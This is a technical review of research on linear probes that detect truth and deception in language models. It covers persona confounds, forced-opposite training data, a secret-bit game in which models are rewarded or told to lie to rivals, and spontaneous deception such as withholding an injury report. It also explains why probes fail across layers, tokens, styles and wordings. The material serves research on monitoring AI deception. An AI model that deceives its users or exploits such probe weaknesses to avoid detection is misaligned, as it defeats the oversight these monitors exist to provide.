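True and false answers can differ in more than truth, even when the facts are well known. To find out what existing probes had learned, von Klinski and colleagues wrote prompts for 15 personas who reject established facts, including a flat-earther, a medieval physician and a citizen of Star Trek's Federation. Each persona had about 100 yes-no questions on which its view is wrong. Three models answered every question twice in a short sentence, once as the ordinary assistant and once in character, producing 8,916 replies. A reply was labeled a lie if it contradicted the assistant's default answer, even if it fit the persona.

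In this version, every false answer follows a persona system prompt and every true one follows the assistant system prompt, so a probe could score perfectly by detecting personas. Von Klinski and colleagues therefore made a second version, in which both answers follow the persona prompt. For example, after "You are a staunch conspiracy theorist", the model processes either its own earlier statement that the Moon landing was real or its in-character statement that the government faked it.

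The tests covered eight linear probes from earlier work and a chat-adapted version of one of them. The table shows AUROC first with each answer under its original prompt, then with both answers under the persona prompt.

| Probe | Difference between its two training classes | Llama 3.3 70B | Gemma 3 27B | Gemma 4 31B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Marks/Bürger truth | True or false statement, as plain text | 0.628 → 0.607 | 0.840 → 0.823 | 0.625 → 0.626 |
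| Marks/Bürger lie | The same statements, as chat replies | 0.899 → 0.885 | 0.735 → 0.668 | 0.672 → 0.215 |
| Zou | Instruction to be honest or untruthful | 0.921 → 0.824 | 0.982 → 0.201 | 0.931 → 0.547 |
| Apollo | Instruction to be honest or dishonest | 0.862 → 0.438 | 0.947 → 0.613 | 0.915 → 0.607 |
| Role-play | Character who tells the truth or deceives | 0.941 → 0.819 | 0.872 → 0.751 | 0.940 → 0.838 |
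| Did-You-Lie | Honest or lying reply, followed by a question about it | 0.901 → 0.328 | 0.962 → 0.595 | 1.000 → 0.171 |
| DolusChat | Honest or dishonest reply to the same prompt | 0.906 → 0.901 | 0.885 → 0.934 | 0.905 → 0.955 |
| Helpful-AI | "Yes" or "no" to "Are you a helpful AI?" | 0.549 → 0.325 | 0.178 → 0.116 | 0.632 → 0.916 |
| Self-description | "Yes" or "no" to "Are you being deceptive?" | 0.196 → 0.655 | 0.360 → 0.500 | 0.473 → 0.471 |

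Most of the probes score well with the original prompts. With the shared prompt, many scores drop sharply, and which ones drop depends on the model. The Marks/Bürger lie probe scores 0.885 on Llama but is inverted on Gemma 4, where it scores 0.215. Zou's probe scores 0.824 on Llama and 0.201 on Gemma 3.

Only DolusChat stays at 0.90 or above on all three models. Each of its training pairs has an honest and a dishonest reply to the same prompt, so the prompt can't reveal the label. It also has by far the most training data, about 130,000 replies, and we can't tell from this comparison how much each advantage contributes.

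Something about the persona prompt causes the drop in these probes' scores. After that prompt, the true answer is improbable, out of character and contrary to the instructions. Putting an answer after a prompt that didn't produce it isn't enough to cause the drop. When von Klinski and colleagues put both answers after the ordinary assistant prompt on Llama, Did-You-Lie scored 0.991 and Apollo 0.819.

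### Three features that accompany truth

Von Klinski and colleagues built a separate test for each of these three features, in which the feature is paired with the false answer. A probe that tracks the feature instead of truth will therefore score near 0.

- **Likelihood.** Chat models usually give true answers a higher probability than false ones. In this test, the model sees a quiz in which wrong answers earn points, with more than a dozen earlier rounds answered mostly wrongly. By then, the false answer to the next question is more probable than the true one in every pair.
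- **Persona belief.** The prompt asks the model to play Nora, who privately thinks that 7 × 6 is 13. It adds that the reply may agree or disagree with Nora.
- **Compliance.** The prompt demands an answer in square brackets. The true answer to 7 + 6 appears as "(13)", which breaks the rule, and the false one as "[11]", which follows it.

Compliance was the hardest case for the probes. On Llama, eight of the nine scored between 0.03 and 0.39. The self-description probe scored 0.956, but its score of 0.000 on persona belief shows that it wasn't tracking truth either.

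The same training recipe often taught different things on different models:

| Probe and test | Llama 3.3 70B | Gemma 3 27B | Gemma 4 31B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Marks/Bürger lie, persona belief | 0.791 | 0.000 | 1.000 |
| Marks/Bürger lie, compliance | 0.105 | 0.035 | 0.044 |
| Zou, likelihood | 0.588 | 0.870 | 0.302 |
| Did-You-Lie, compliance | 0.141 | 0.625 | 0.990 |
| DolusChat, compliance | 0.032 | 0.989 | 0.355 |

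For example, the Marks/Bürger lie probe perfectly followed Nora's belief on Gemma 3 and the truth on Gemma 4, although its training data included the same statements about cities and Spanish words for both models. Von Klinski and colleagues chose the layer separately for each probe, so part of the variation may come from that choice.

These tests don't fully predict how well a probe works with personas. The DolusChat probe has the worst compliance score of any probe on Llama, but it scores 0.901 on the same model with the shared persona prompt, where the true answer also goes against the instructions. The model may represent following a formatting rule and staying in character as different features, even though both are forms of obedience.

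Other work points to similar confounds. Apollo Research concluded that its probe may partly detect text about deception instead of deceptive text, because it responded far less to ordinary replies unrelated to deception. *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?* (2026) warns that truth probes may track how coherent or likely a statement is. It also reports that its truth probe is nearly at right angles to a probe that separates what people in a past era believed from what was false in that era. This suggests that a model can represent belief within a role separately from truth, so training data can in principle separate the two.

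Training on a model's own lies doesn't by itself remove confounds. On Anthropic's alignment blog, Hopkins and colleagues describe fine-tuning open models to recognise lies those same models had told. AUROC rose from 0.60 to 0.95 on familiar kinds of lies but reached only about 0.70 to 0.75 on new kinds.

### Forced-opposite questions

As a remedy, von Klinski and colleagues propose adding training examples in which the confounds are negatively correlated with truth, which they call forced-opposite questions. For example, the system prompt tells the model to answer "No" to every question, and the user asks whether oxygen has the symbol O. The training data include both answers. "Yes" is labeled "true", although it is disobedient and very improbable, and "No" is labeled "false". All three models gave the obedient wrong answer more than 99% of the two answers' combined probability.

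The full training set gives equal weight to affirmative statements, negated statements and forced-opposite questions. The probe is an ordinary logistic regression on the token that ends the model's turn. With the original prompts, its AUROC was 0.980 on Llama, 0.945 on Gemma 3 and 0.964 on Gemma 4. With the shared persona prompt, its AUROC was 0.976 on Llama, 0.900 on Gemma 3 and 0.988 on Gemma 4. On the three confound tests, it never scored below 0.988.

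The confound results are weaker evidence than they look, because the training data were designed to break two of the same three links. The persona results are more convincing, since no persona appears in the training data. On Llama, von Klinski and colleagues also measured what each change to the original Marks/Bürger truth probe contributed:

| Training data and token | Shared persona prompt | Compliance |
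|---|---|---|
| Plain statements, last token of the statement | 0.607 | 0.070 |
| Plain statements, end-of-turn token | 0.898 | 0.164 |
| Statements as chat replies, end-of-turn token | 0.885 | 0.105 |
| The same, with forced-opposite questions | 0.975 | 1.000 |

On Llama, the choice of token accounts for most of the improvement on personas. The forced-opposite questions fix the compliance problem and add a further 0.09 on personas. On Gemma 4, the statements in chat form gave only 0.215, so adding forced-opposite questions made a much larger difference.

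A low probe score is therefore weak evidence that a model lacks a usable truth direction. Someone who tried only the Marks/Bürger lie probe would conclude that Llama has one under a persona prompt and that Gemma 4 doesn't. With better training data, Gemma 4 scores slightly higher than Llama. The model still matters, because the same flaw in the data lowers scores more on some models than on others. But before attributing a low score to the model, researchers should check whether they get the same result with training data that don't have the flaw.

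The new probe was weakest on fictional personas, with an AUROC of only 0.693 on Gemma 3 for a wizard from the world of Harry Potter. These failures remain unexplained, although Von Klinski and colleagues suggest that pretraining text describes fictional worlds so thoroughly that facts about them become entangled with facts about the real world.

The Did-You-Lie probe on Gemma 4 scored 1.000, 1.000 and 0.990 on the three confound tests and 1.000 on personas with their original prompts, but only 0.171 on personas with the shared prompt. None of the three confounds easily explains the low score. The persona prompt may affect the model's answer to the follow-up question. If the model is playing a conspiracy theorist and says that the Moon landing was real, it has lied in character. The Nora prompt would not reveal this problem, because it explicitly allows either answer.

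### Contexts where truth and the expected answer coincide

Researchers often train a truth probe on situations where they expect the model to be honest and then apply it where the model may lie. *The Truth Was Never Gone* shows how this can fail in a simple game. A system prompt gives the model a secret bit, 0 or 1, and a user who claims to be an ally or a rival asks for it. The model should give an ally the correct bit and a rival the wrong one.

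| User | Secret bit | Expected answer |
|---|---|---|
| Ally | 0 | 0 |
| Ally | 1 | 1 |
| Rival | 0 | 1 |
| Rival | 1 | 0 |

For allies, the last two columns are identical. Training a probe for the secret bit and training one for the expected answer is then the same calculation, and it produces the same weights. For rivals, the columns are opposites, so every pair of trials that the probe ranks correctly for one label is in the wrong order for the other. On rival trials, therefore,

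AUROC for truth + AUROC for the expected answer = 1.

An AUROC of 0 for truth means that the probe tracks the expected answer perfectly. It is not a sign that information about truth is hidden or missing in the model.

The experiments used several models, some rewarded for deceiving rivals and others simply told to do so. In the main version, the prompt also assigns a random letter to each value on every trial, so that a probe can't succeed by reading which letter comes next. These are the AUROCs for truth on rival trials, at the final layer:

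| Model | Trained on allies only | Trained on allies and rivals |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-9B, rewarded, mean of three runs | 0.006 | 1.000 |
| Gemma-2-9B, rewarded under a revised scheme | 0.000 | 1.000 |
| Qwen2.5-14B, told to deceive | 0.019 | 1.000 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, rewarded, lies to every rival | 0.056 | 1.000 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, rewarded, gives every rival the same answer | 0.815 | 1.000 |
| Mistral-7B, rewarded, gives every rival the same answer | 0.969 | 1.000 |

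The two Llama models started from the same weights and differed only in their reward training settings. Ally-only data gave an inverted probe on one and a fairly good truth probe on the other. The labels were consistent with both outcomes, and what each model had learned to do influenced which one occurred.

Training on both kinds of user means the labels no longer always match the expected answers, which rules out a probe for the expected answer. Forced-opposite questions work for the same reason. But the mixed probes also had about twice as many training examples, and the study didn't compare probes trained on equal amounts of data. Mixed probes also need labelled examples of deception, which may not exist for a model not yet caught lying.

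The prompt also states the secret bit, so the mixed probes might just read a copy of it. In a harder version, Gemma-2-9B had to work out the bit by comparing the lengths of two queues. The mixed probe was at chance up to layer 16 and then rose to 1.000, which suggests that it read the result of the comparison. However, no model reliably deceived rivals in the harder version, so that version doesn't fully reproduce the main result.

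Checking the probe on more honest examples won't reveal the problem. On Llama-3.1-8B, the study trained a separate ally-only probe for each of 14 wordings of the instruction to deceive. Their scores on rival trials ranged from 0.080 to 1.000. A single probe, trained with a fifteenth wording and then left unchanged, scored between 0.875 and 1.000 on the same 14. For one wording, the probe trained on that wording and the unchanged probe were both 100% accurate on held-out ally trials, but on the same rival trials the first scored 0.080 and the second 0.986.

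Keeping one probe fixed isn't always safer than refitting it. On one Gemma model, a mixed probe trained on the stated bit fell to 0.282 on the queue version, while a newly trained probe reached 1.000. Comparing the two helps show whether a difference between conditions comes from the activations or from the fitting.

The wording of training instructions affects lie probes too. *Building Better Deception Probes Using Targeted Instruction Pairs* (Natarajan, Jain and colleagues, 2026) found that probes trained on a pair of honest and deceptive instructions can pick up spurious correlations and flag honest replies as deceptive. *The Truth Was Never Gone* reports that Natarajan and colleagues fitted about 2,000 probes and attributed 70.6% of the variance in AUROC to the choice of instruction pair.

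In the same game, an apparent effect of training later disappeared. On Llama-3.1-8B, in a version without the random letters, an ally-only probe scored 0.000 on the model rewarded for deceiving and between 0.985 and 0.998 on the model told to deceive. Reward training seemed to have changed how the model represents the truth, but the two models also behaved differently. The instructed model lied to rivals only 73.5% of the time and gave allies the right answer only 90.2% of the time.

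*The Truth Was Never Gone* then compared eight pairs of Gemma and Qwen models in which both members always told allies the truth and lied to rivals. Both members of every pair scored 0.000. No matched pair of Llama models was available, so an effect specific to Llama remains possible, but the original comparison isn't good evidence for one.

### Writing style and model size

Narrow training data can also create a false trend with model size. In *Pressure-Testing Deception Probes in LLMs*, for example, probes on Gemma 3 models had an AUROC of at least 0.998 on text like the training data, but their performance collapsed when the study applied eight changes of style. An online summary of the paper lists pirate speech, slang and sarcasm among the styles and gives a mean AUROC of 0.759 for the 4-billion-parameter model and 0.485 for the 27-billion-parameter one. From these numbers alone, a reader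 might conclude that deception is harder to detect in larger models.

The decline disappeared when the training data covered more styles. Probes trained on the original text plus four of the styles reached mean AUROCs on the other four of 0.979 for the smaller model and 0.983 for the larger one. Both models had contained the information, but a probe could fit the original training data without using features that hold across styles. The larger model may have done worse with that data because it represents style more distinctly, which would give a narrowly trained probe more style-specific features to rely on by mistake.

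This evidence covers one model family, and the study tried the broader training only on the 4- and 27-billion-parameter models. The study labelled each reply by whether the model had been told to be honest or to lie. According to the summary, 29% to 41% of the replies labelled deceptive may not have been deceptive, because the models sometimes answered correctly when told to lie. The improved probes may therefore detect the instruction reliably across styles but detect actual lies less well.

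### Unfamiliar wording

More varied training data may not help if the model separates true and false statements less clearly when the wording is unusual. Haller and colleagues tested for this by training and testing new probes on altered true and false statements. They added typos or stray punctuation, changed the word order to resemble Yoda's speech, negated the statements, or translated them into French and Spanish. Each probe's training and test data had the same alteration, so a mismatch between them can't explain poor results.

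They measured how unfamiliar the text was by its perplexity, which is the exponential of the model's average surprise per token:

perplexity = exp(−(1/N) Σ log pᵢ)

Here N is the number of tokens and pᵢ is the probability that the model gave to token i before processing it. If every token had a probability of 1/20, perplexity would be 20. For models whose pretraining text is public, wording that was rarer in that text tended to have higher perplexity.

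AUROC generally fell as perplexity rose, but the rate varied widely between models. Haller and colleagues fitted a line to each model's results on the simple true-false statements. With a small neural network as the probe, the slope was −0.07 for Gemma 3 4B and −1.53 for Llama 3.1 70B, with most models in between. On Llama 3.1 8B, the slopes were similar for a linear probe (−0.43) and the neural network (−0.46).

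The steep slope for the 70-billion-parameter model is hard to interpret. The same typo usually raises a stronger model's perplexity less, so the same loss of AUROC gives a steeper slope. Haller and colleagues call the slopes standardised, but a fully standardised slope with one predictor can't go below −1, so the scale is unclear. Comparing AUROC directly for each kind of alteration would show more clearly whether larger models are more fragile.

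Filtering for known facts didn't prevent the decline. On exam questions that Llama 3.1 8B answered correctly, AUROC started higher but fell at least as fast as on the full set (slopes of −0.67 and −0.53, respectively).

The kind of alteration also mattered. Translation lowered AUROC a lot without measurably raising perplexity. Negation had almost no effect when Haller and colleagues trained new probes on the negated text. Levinstein and Herrmann's probes failed on negated sentences, but they had been trained mostly on affirmative ones. The model can therefore separate true from false negated statements even when a probe trained on affirmative statements can't.

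When a probe fails on a new kind of text, training a new probe on that text can help explain why. If the new probe succeeds, the original training data were too narrow. If it also fails, the model may represent truth less clearly on that text, or it may represent truth at a different layer. Haller and colleagues chose each layer using the unaltered statements and kept it for the altered ones, so their results can't rule out the second explanation.

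## Choosing the layer, the token and the prompt format

A probe uses the activation from one layer and usually one token, and a poor choice of either can make the probe fail on a model that represents truth well. This can distort comparisons between models, because a layer, token and prompt format that work for one model may not work for another.

### The variance ratio

Bao and colleagues chose each model's layer by the ratio of the variance between the true and false classes to the variance within them:

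R = (‖μ_true − μ‖² + ‖μ_false − μ‖²) / (V_true + V_false)

Here μ is the average activation over all statements, μ_true and μ_false are the averages for the true and false ones, and V_true and V_false are the variances within each group. The squared distances and the variances are averages over the entries of the activation. The layer with the highest R is the one to probe.

R peaked clearly at layer 12 in Llama-3.1-8B, but in Llama-2-7B only the translation statements had a clear peak.

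A linear probe can work even when R is low. Suppose activations have 100 entries and truth affects only the first, which averages +5 for true statements and −5 for false ones. If every entry has a variance of 1 within each class, R is 0.25. If the other 99 entries have a variance of 9 instead, R falls to about 0.03, but a probe that uses only the first entry works as well as before.

R can also be low because Bao and colleagues combined affirmative and negated statements in each topic's curve. If true affirmative statements lie at +1 along some direction and true negated ones at −1, with the signs reversed for false statements, the true and false statements both average to 0. This may be why Llama-2-7B has flat curves, since probes trained on its affirmative statements failed on the negated ones for all six topics.

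### Copying a layer from another model

Bao and colleagues' criterion selected these layers for the base models. For the chat versions, it selected the same layer or the next one.

| Model | Number of layers | Chosen layer | Relative depth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B | 32 | 12 | 0.38 |
| Llama-2-13B | 40 | 13 | 0.33 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 32 | 12 | 0.38 |
| Mistral-7B | 32 | 13 | 0.41 |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 80 | 33 | 0.41 |

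Reusing layer 12 from the 8-billion-parameter Llama in the 70-billion-parameter one would put the probe only 15% of the way through the model. That depth corresponds to layer 5 in the smaller model, where probes trained on city facts rank negated facts in the wrong order.

Copying the relative depth is safer. Sadeghi and Becker (2026), in *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions*, fitted probes at ten relative depths in Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen3.5-9B and Gemma-3-12B. The probes separated true from false answers to TruthfulQA questions, with different questions for training and testing. These are some of the AUROCs:

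| Relative depth | Llama | Qwen | Gemma |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.125 | 0.886 | 0.874 | 0.821 |
| 0.25 | 0.931 | 0.916 | 0.894 |
| 0.375 | 0.958 | 0.938 | 0.947 |
| 0.4375 | 0.960 | 0.961 | 0.968 |
| 0.5 | 0.959 | 0.966 | 0.971 |
| 0.625 | 0.948 | 0.961 | 0.959 |
| 0.875 | 0.937 | 0.945 | 0.949 |

At a depth of 0.4375, each of the three models scores within 0.005 of its best layer. A poor choice of depth would change the ranking of the models. Gemma is 0.065 behind Llama at a depth of 0.125 but 0.012 ahead at 0.5.

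The curves are nearly flat from 0.375 onward when the test data is of the same kind as the training data. On new kinds of data, the choice of layer can matter much more.

### When the layer decides whether a probe transfers

*Asymmetries in Spontaneous and Instructed Deception* (Luikham, 2026) compares two kinds of deception in Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct. In both, the system prompt describes a situation and states a fact, and the user asks about that fact. For instructed deception, the system prompt also includes an instruction to answer honestly or deceptively. For spontaneous deception, it includes only a motive to deceive. In one scenario, for example, the model compiles a factory's safety logs, and reporting an injury will bring heavy fines. A language model judge labels each spontaneous reply as honest or deceptive.

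Luikham trained logistic regression probes on each kind of deception and tested them on both. The table shows balanced accuracy by layer.

| Training data → test data | 20 | 25 | 30 | 35 | 40 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Instructed → instructed | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 |
| Instructed → spontaneous | 0.500 | 0.500 | 0.638 | 0.873 | 0.851 |
| Spontaneous → spontaneous | 0.918 | 0.914 | 0.922 | 0.929 | 0.922 |
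| Spontaneous → instructed | 0.870 | 0.820 | 0.980 | 0.980 | 0.970 |

At layer 35, probes trained on instructed deception detect most of this model's spontaneous deception. Someone who tested only layers 20 and 25 would conclude that such probes can't detect it. Scores on instructed deception don't help choose the layer, because they are perfect at every layer. A probe trained on spontaneous replies scores 0.918 at layer 20, so the model's activations there do differ between honest and deceptive spontaneous replies.

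The failure at layer 20 may be partly due to the threshold. The score of exactly 0.500 suggests that the probe put every reply in the same class, and Luikham warns that this happens. It is especially likely here because the instructed probe learned from the last token of the prompt, but Luikham applied it to the tokens of the reply, where its outputs may be higher or lower overall. At layer 35, the instructed probe's AUROC was 0.918. An AUROC for layer 20 would show whether the probe also ranks replies poorly at that layer or only has the wrong threshold.

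Layer 35 of 80 is at a relative depth of 0.4375, the same depth that worked for Sadeghi and Becker's three models. This match suggests a starting point, but Luikham's result comes from a single model.

### Harder statements need later layers

*Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs* examined how the best layer depends on the task. It covers Llama-3.2-3B, Llama-3.1-8B, Gemma-2-2B and Gemma-2-9B, all in their chat versions, and two series of increasingly difficult statements:

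| Task | What the model must check |
|---|---|
| F0 | One fact: Paris is in France |
| F1 | One negated fact: Paris is not in Australia |
| F2 | Two facts joined by "and" |
| F3 | How many of two cities are in a country |
| F4 | How many of five cities are in a country |
| F5 | How many of six cities are in each of two countries |
| A1 | One arithmetic operation: 37 + 15 = 52 |
| A2 | Two operations: (37 + 15) − 4 = 48 |
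| A3 | Three operations: (37 + 15)/(12 − 8) = 13 |

On Llama-3.1-8B, probes trained and tested on the same task were almost perfect on F0 to F3 from the early or middle layers. They reached their best scores on arithmetic and the harder counting tasks in much later layers. At layer 12, which Bao and colleagues' criterion selects for the base version of this model, the AUROC for one-step arithmetic was only about 0.65. A researcher who used that layer for arithmetic would wrongly conclude that the model barely distinguishes right sums from wrong ones.

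Layer 12 may also be too early for negation. The study measured how much of the truth-related variation lies along a direction that reverses for negated statements, and how much lies along one that doesn't. At layer 7, the shares were about 0.38 and 0.10. Both were about 0.33 at layer 12, and by layer 16 the direction that works for both kinds of statement had the larger share. Bao and colleagues' probes on Llama-3.1-8B succeeded on negated statements for only four of six topics, and a slightly later layer might have given a better result.

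Transfer to the harder counting tasks stayed poor on all four models, even with a better choice of layer. At layer 25, a probe trained on F3 had an AUROC of 0.57 on F4, while one trained on F4 itself reached 0.82. Performance dropped as soon as the list grew from two cities to three, possibly because the model can check two cities without counting.

### Asking the model to judge the statement

Most truth probes use activations from a bare statement. *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs* compared this with a prompt that asks "Is the following correct?" before the statement and adds "Answer:" after it, along with several similar prompts. These are the mean AUROCs on F0 to F2 for probes trained on arithmetic, at layer 25 of Llama-3.1-8B:

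| Training task | Bare statements | With an instruction to judge |
|---|---|---|
| A1 | 0.96 | 1.0 |
| A2 | Weak transfer | 0.96 |

The result for A2 with bare statements suggests that the model represents truth differently for arithmetic and for facts, but one direction works for both when the prompt includes an instruction.

The improvement seems to depend on taking activations at a token where the model has already processed the statement and is about to output a judgment. When the study replaced the instruction with a nonsense sentence or a request to read the statement, keeping the prompt the same length, the probe transferred about as well as it did with bare statements, so extra words alone don't explain the improvement. Changing the final colon to a period barely changed the direction, but dropping the word "Answer" while keeping the question brought it close to the direction for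 bare statements.

At that token, however, the probe may detect the answer the model is about to give instead of whether the statement is true. These can differ when the model has a reason to lie. In the secret-bit game of *The Truth Was Never Gone*, the truth remained readable at middle layers even when the final-layer probe had reversed.

The instruction's benefit varies by model and task. It mainly improved transfer to simple facts from arithmetic in the Llama models and from counting in the Gemma models. With the "Is the following correct?" prompt, a probe trained and tested on three-step arithmetic reached only 0.59. At some layers, probes trained on bare statements also lost much of their accuracy on simple facts when the test prompts contained the instruction. Training and test data should therefore use the same prompt format, and comparisons between models should include more than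 one format.

### Which token to use

Sadeghi and Becker compared the usual choice, the last token, with two ways of using every token in a TruthfulQA answer. Mean pooling averages the activations and fits a new probe to the averages. Max pooling applies the last-token probe to every token and keeps the highest score. These are the AUROCs:

| Method | Llama-3.1-8B | Qwen3.5-9B | Gemma-3-12B |
|---|---|---|---|
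| Last token | 0.957 | 0.957 | 0.969 |
| Mean pooling | 0.941 | 0.950 | 0.956 |
| Max pooling | 0.906 | 0.865 | 0.868 |

Averaging reduces performance only slightly, but max pooling reduces it by up to 0.10, and the drop is about twice as large on Qwen and Gemma as on Llama. A direction fitted at the last token evidently doesn't work well at earlier tokens. A probe trained on all the tokens might do better with max pooling, but Sadeghi and Becker didn't test this.

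In *The Trilemma of Truth in Large Language Models* (2025), Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad object to relying on the last token. In "Boston is in the US.", the last token is the period, and a probe there works only if the model has carried forward information from the words that determine whether the claim is true. They suggest probing where the claim becomes true or false, and letting the method find that position. They also found that last-token probes classify words such as "the" and "city" with high confidence, before the sentence contains a claim. This may be one reason max pooling does badly.

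Researchers can also probe a chat model at the special token that ends its turn. This token is the same after every reply, so the probe doesn't have to work across different final words. When von Klinski and colleagues moved the Marks/Bürger truth probe to this token on Llama 3.3 70B, the probe's persona scores rose sharply, but its score on the persona-belief test fell from 0.621 to 0.465. The new position therefore didn't remove the probe's confounds.

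A probe that has to give a warning before the model replies can use only the prompt. In Luikham's experiment, a layer 35 probe on the last prompt token detected spontaneous deception with a balanced accuracy of only 0.530, compared with 0.934 for a probe on the reply tokens. Whether the reply will be deceptive may not yet be determined at the last prompt token, or it may be determined in a way that a linear probe can't detect.

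The same token was useful for changing the model's behaviour. Luikham derived directions from spontaneous omissions, in which the model withholds relevant facts, and subtracted them from the activations while the model wrote new replies. A judge rated how much the replies omitted, from 0 to 100. The direction from the last prompt token lowered the average from 49.7 to 14.0, while with the direction from the reply tokens the average was 55.2. Activations at a token can therefore affect deception even when probes detect it poorly there.

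A probe can also use the model's answer to a follow-up question, as Cooney's Did-You-Lie probe does. On prompted lies, its median balanced accuracy was 0.81, compared with 0.85 for the Apollo probe, which averages over the reply. The two probes also differ in their training data, so measuring the effect of the token alone would require training both on the same conversations.

### When validation picks too early a layer

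Choosing the layer on held-out training data avoids using the test data, but it can still give a bad layer. Von Klinski and colleagues chose the earliest layer with the highest AUROC on such data. On Llama 3.3 70B, this gave a layer near the middle for most probes, but layers 4 and 5 of 80 for the Apollo and self-description probes.

Early layers can probably separate the honest and dishonest instructions in the Apollo probe's training data perfectly. If so, later layers can at best tie with them, and the rule picks the earliest layer. This can happen whenever the validation data contain the same shortcut as the training data. *Probing and Steering for Safety-Relevant Behaviours in Large Language Models* also picks the earliest layer with the best cross-validated score on training data, so it could have the same problem.

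Von Klinski and colleagues instead used a separate role-play dataset to choose the layers for these two probes, which gave layers 22 and 36. With the original persona prompts, the Apollo probe's AUROC was 0.645 at layer 4 and 0.862 at layer 22. With both answers under the persona prompt, it was 0.472 at layer 4 and 0.438 at layer 22, so the later layer helped only where the system prompt revealed the label.

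The ten probes in that study used layers ranging from 18 to 36 of the same model, so the best layer depends on the training data and token as well as the model.

### Selection bias

Trying every layer on the test data and reporting the best score makes a probe look too good. Suppose 40 layers are equally good, and each measured AUROC has independent, normally distributed noise with a standard deviation of 0.03. The highest of 40 such values is on average 2.16 standard deviations above the true one, so the bias is

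0.03 × 2.16 ≈ 0.065

and a true AUROC of 0.80 would look like 0.865. Noise of this size is realistic, since it is about the standard error of an AUROC of 0.80 measured on 100 true and 100 false statements.

In practice, all the layers are tested on the same statements and neighbouring layers have similar activations, so their errors are correlated. If the errors of any two layers have correlation ρ, the bias shrinks to √(1 − ρ) times its value for independent errors. With ρ = 0.9, the bias is about 0.02.

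Selection bias also favours deeper models, because they have more layers to choose from. If each layer's score has independent noise with a standard deviation of 0.03, picking the best of 80 layers inflates the score by about 0.01 more than picking the best of 32, even if both models are equally easy to probe.

Jeon, Cho and Suh (2026), in *Controlled Evaluation of EEG Foundation Models*, probed models of brain recordings layer by layer and measured how much choosing the layer on test data inflates the score. The best test score over all layers exceeded the test score of the layer chosen on validation data by 0.034 on average and by as much as 0.191. In 9 of 36 cases, the selection method changed whether an inner layer appeared to beat the output layer. These figures are probably an upper estimate of the bias, because some of the difference may be a real loss from validation data picking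 a worse layer.

The bias can also be very small. Sadeghi and Becker chose the layer on half of their held-out questions and tested it on the other half, and their conclusions barely changed. Their 2,938 held-out answers kept the noise low.

A procedure that avoids both selection bias and overly early layers is:

1. Divide the data into training, selection and test sets by fact or question, so that versions of the same statement never end up in different sets.
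2. Include at least one kind of text in the selection set that is absent from the training set, such as negated statements or a different prompt format. Keep another new kind for the test set.
3. For each model, fit probes at about ten relative depths and at two or three token positions.
4. Choose the combination with the best score on the selection set. If several neighbouring layers are about equally good, take one from the middle of the range instead of the earliest.
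5. Fix the layer, token, prompt format and threshold, then run the test once.

Each combination of layer, token and prompt format counts as a separate attempt. Ten layers, three tokens and two prompt formats make 60 combinations, so choosing the best one on the test data would inflate the probe's measured accuracy more than choosing the best of 40 layers. Researchers comparing models should try the same number of combinations on each.

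Another option is to average probe scores over all the layers, as *HalluTracer* (2026) does. In all 18 combinations of model and dataset, the average had a held-out AUROC 0.006 to 0.052 higher than the single layer that did best in training. In some of these combinations, the best layer changed from one training split to another, which makes any single choice unreliable. But the average includes early layers, whose probes may rank statements in the wrong order on new kinds of text, so it needs the same transfer tests as a single-layer probe.

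## Predicting whether a model's own answer is correct

A correctness probe's labels depend on what each model answers, so researchers can't reuse the same labelled statements for every model, as they can with a truth probe. They have to ask each model a set of questions, grade its answers and label each activation with the grade. They also need the questions that the model gets wrong, which someone training a truth probe would filter out. Every grading mistake becomes a labelling error. For example, the grader that Gulati and Wunder (2026) used for competition mathematics in *Auditing the Judge* marks 0.5 as wrong when the reference answer is written as 1/2.

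Current methods build on three earlier ones. Kadavath and colleagues (2022) asked models whether their own answers were true and used the probability of "True" as a confidence score. Kossen and colleagues (2024) trained probes to predict semantic entropy, a measure of how much a model's answers vary in meaning. Orgad, Toker and colleagues (2025), in *Language Models Know More Than They Show*, trained linear classifiers on the tokens that contain the exact answer. They found that the classifiers transferred only between tasks that need similar skills.

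### Semantic entropy

To compute semantic entropy, researchers sample several answers to one question, group the answers that mean the same thing, and calculate

H = −Σ pₖ ln pₖ

where pₖ is the share of answers in group k. Suppose a model answers ten times when asked for the capital of Australia. Seven answers mean Canberra, two mean Sydney and one means Melbourne. The entropy is −(0.7 ln 0.7 + 0.2 ln 0.2 + 0.1 ln 0.1), or 0.80 nats, the unit that goes with natural logarithms. Ten different answers would give ln 10, or 2.30.

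If all ten answers mean Sydney, they form one group with a share of 1, so the entropy is zero. The entropy is also zero if all ten mean Canberra. An uncertainty probe trained on these labels learns to give both cases the same score, so even a well-trained probe misses consistent mistakes.

The effect on error detection depends on what share of a model's errors are consistent. Suppose right answers always have zero entropy and a probe predicts entropy perfectly. If 20% of the model's errors are consistent, the probe detects errors with an AUROC of 0.8 × 1 + 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.90, since ties count as half. If 60% are consistent, the AUROC is 0.70, even though the probe predicts entropy just as well.

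Correctness probes may miss some of these mistakes too. *Do LLMs Really Know What They Don’t Know?* (Cheang, Chan and colleagues, 2026) found that the activations for one class of wrong answers largely overlap with those for right answers, so standard detectors fail on them. The activations for another class form distinct clusters that are easy to detect. The paper concludes that internal states mainly reflect whether the model is recalling knowledge, and a model can recall something false.

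Semantic entropy needs no answer key, but the labels are noisy when researchers take few samples. For example, if a model gives an answer 10% of the time, ten samples will miss that answer in 35% of cases (0.9¹⁰ ≈ 0.35).

### Before the answer, after it, or at a judgement

A probe on the last prompt token makes its prediction before the model starts to answer, so it gives every answer sampled for the same question the same score and can only rank questions. If the model answers a question correctly 60% of the time, for example, the probe's AUROC among answers to that question is exactly 0.5.

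A probe on the last token of the answer can use the answer itself, including features such as its length. Researchers can also add the word "True" or "False", or a question about whether the answer is correct, after the answer and take the activation from a token in the added text. As with truth probes, a probe at that token may be detecting the verdict the model is about to give.

In *Code Correctness Is Linearly Decodable from LLM Hidden States Before Generation*, Di Cicco (2026) tested whether logistic regression could predict which of 444 programming tasks Qwen3-4B-Instruct would solve at the first attempt. The model solved 40% of them. Using the hidden state at the last prompt token, before the model wrote any code, the probe reached an AUROC of 0.881, averaged over 50 random splits. Di Cicco chose the layer within each training set, which avoids selection bias.

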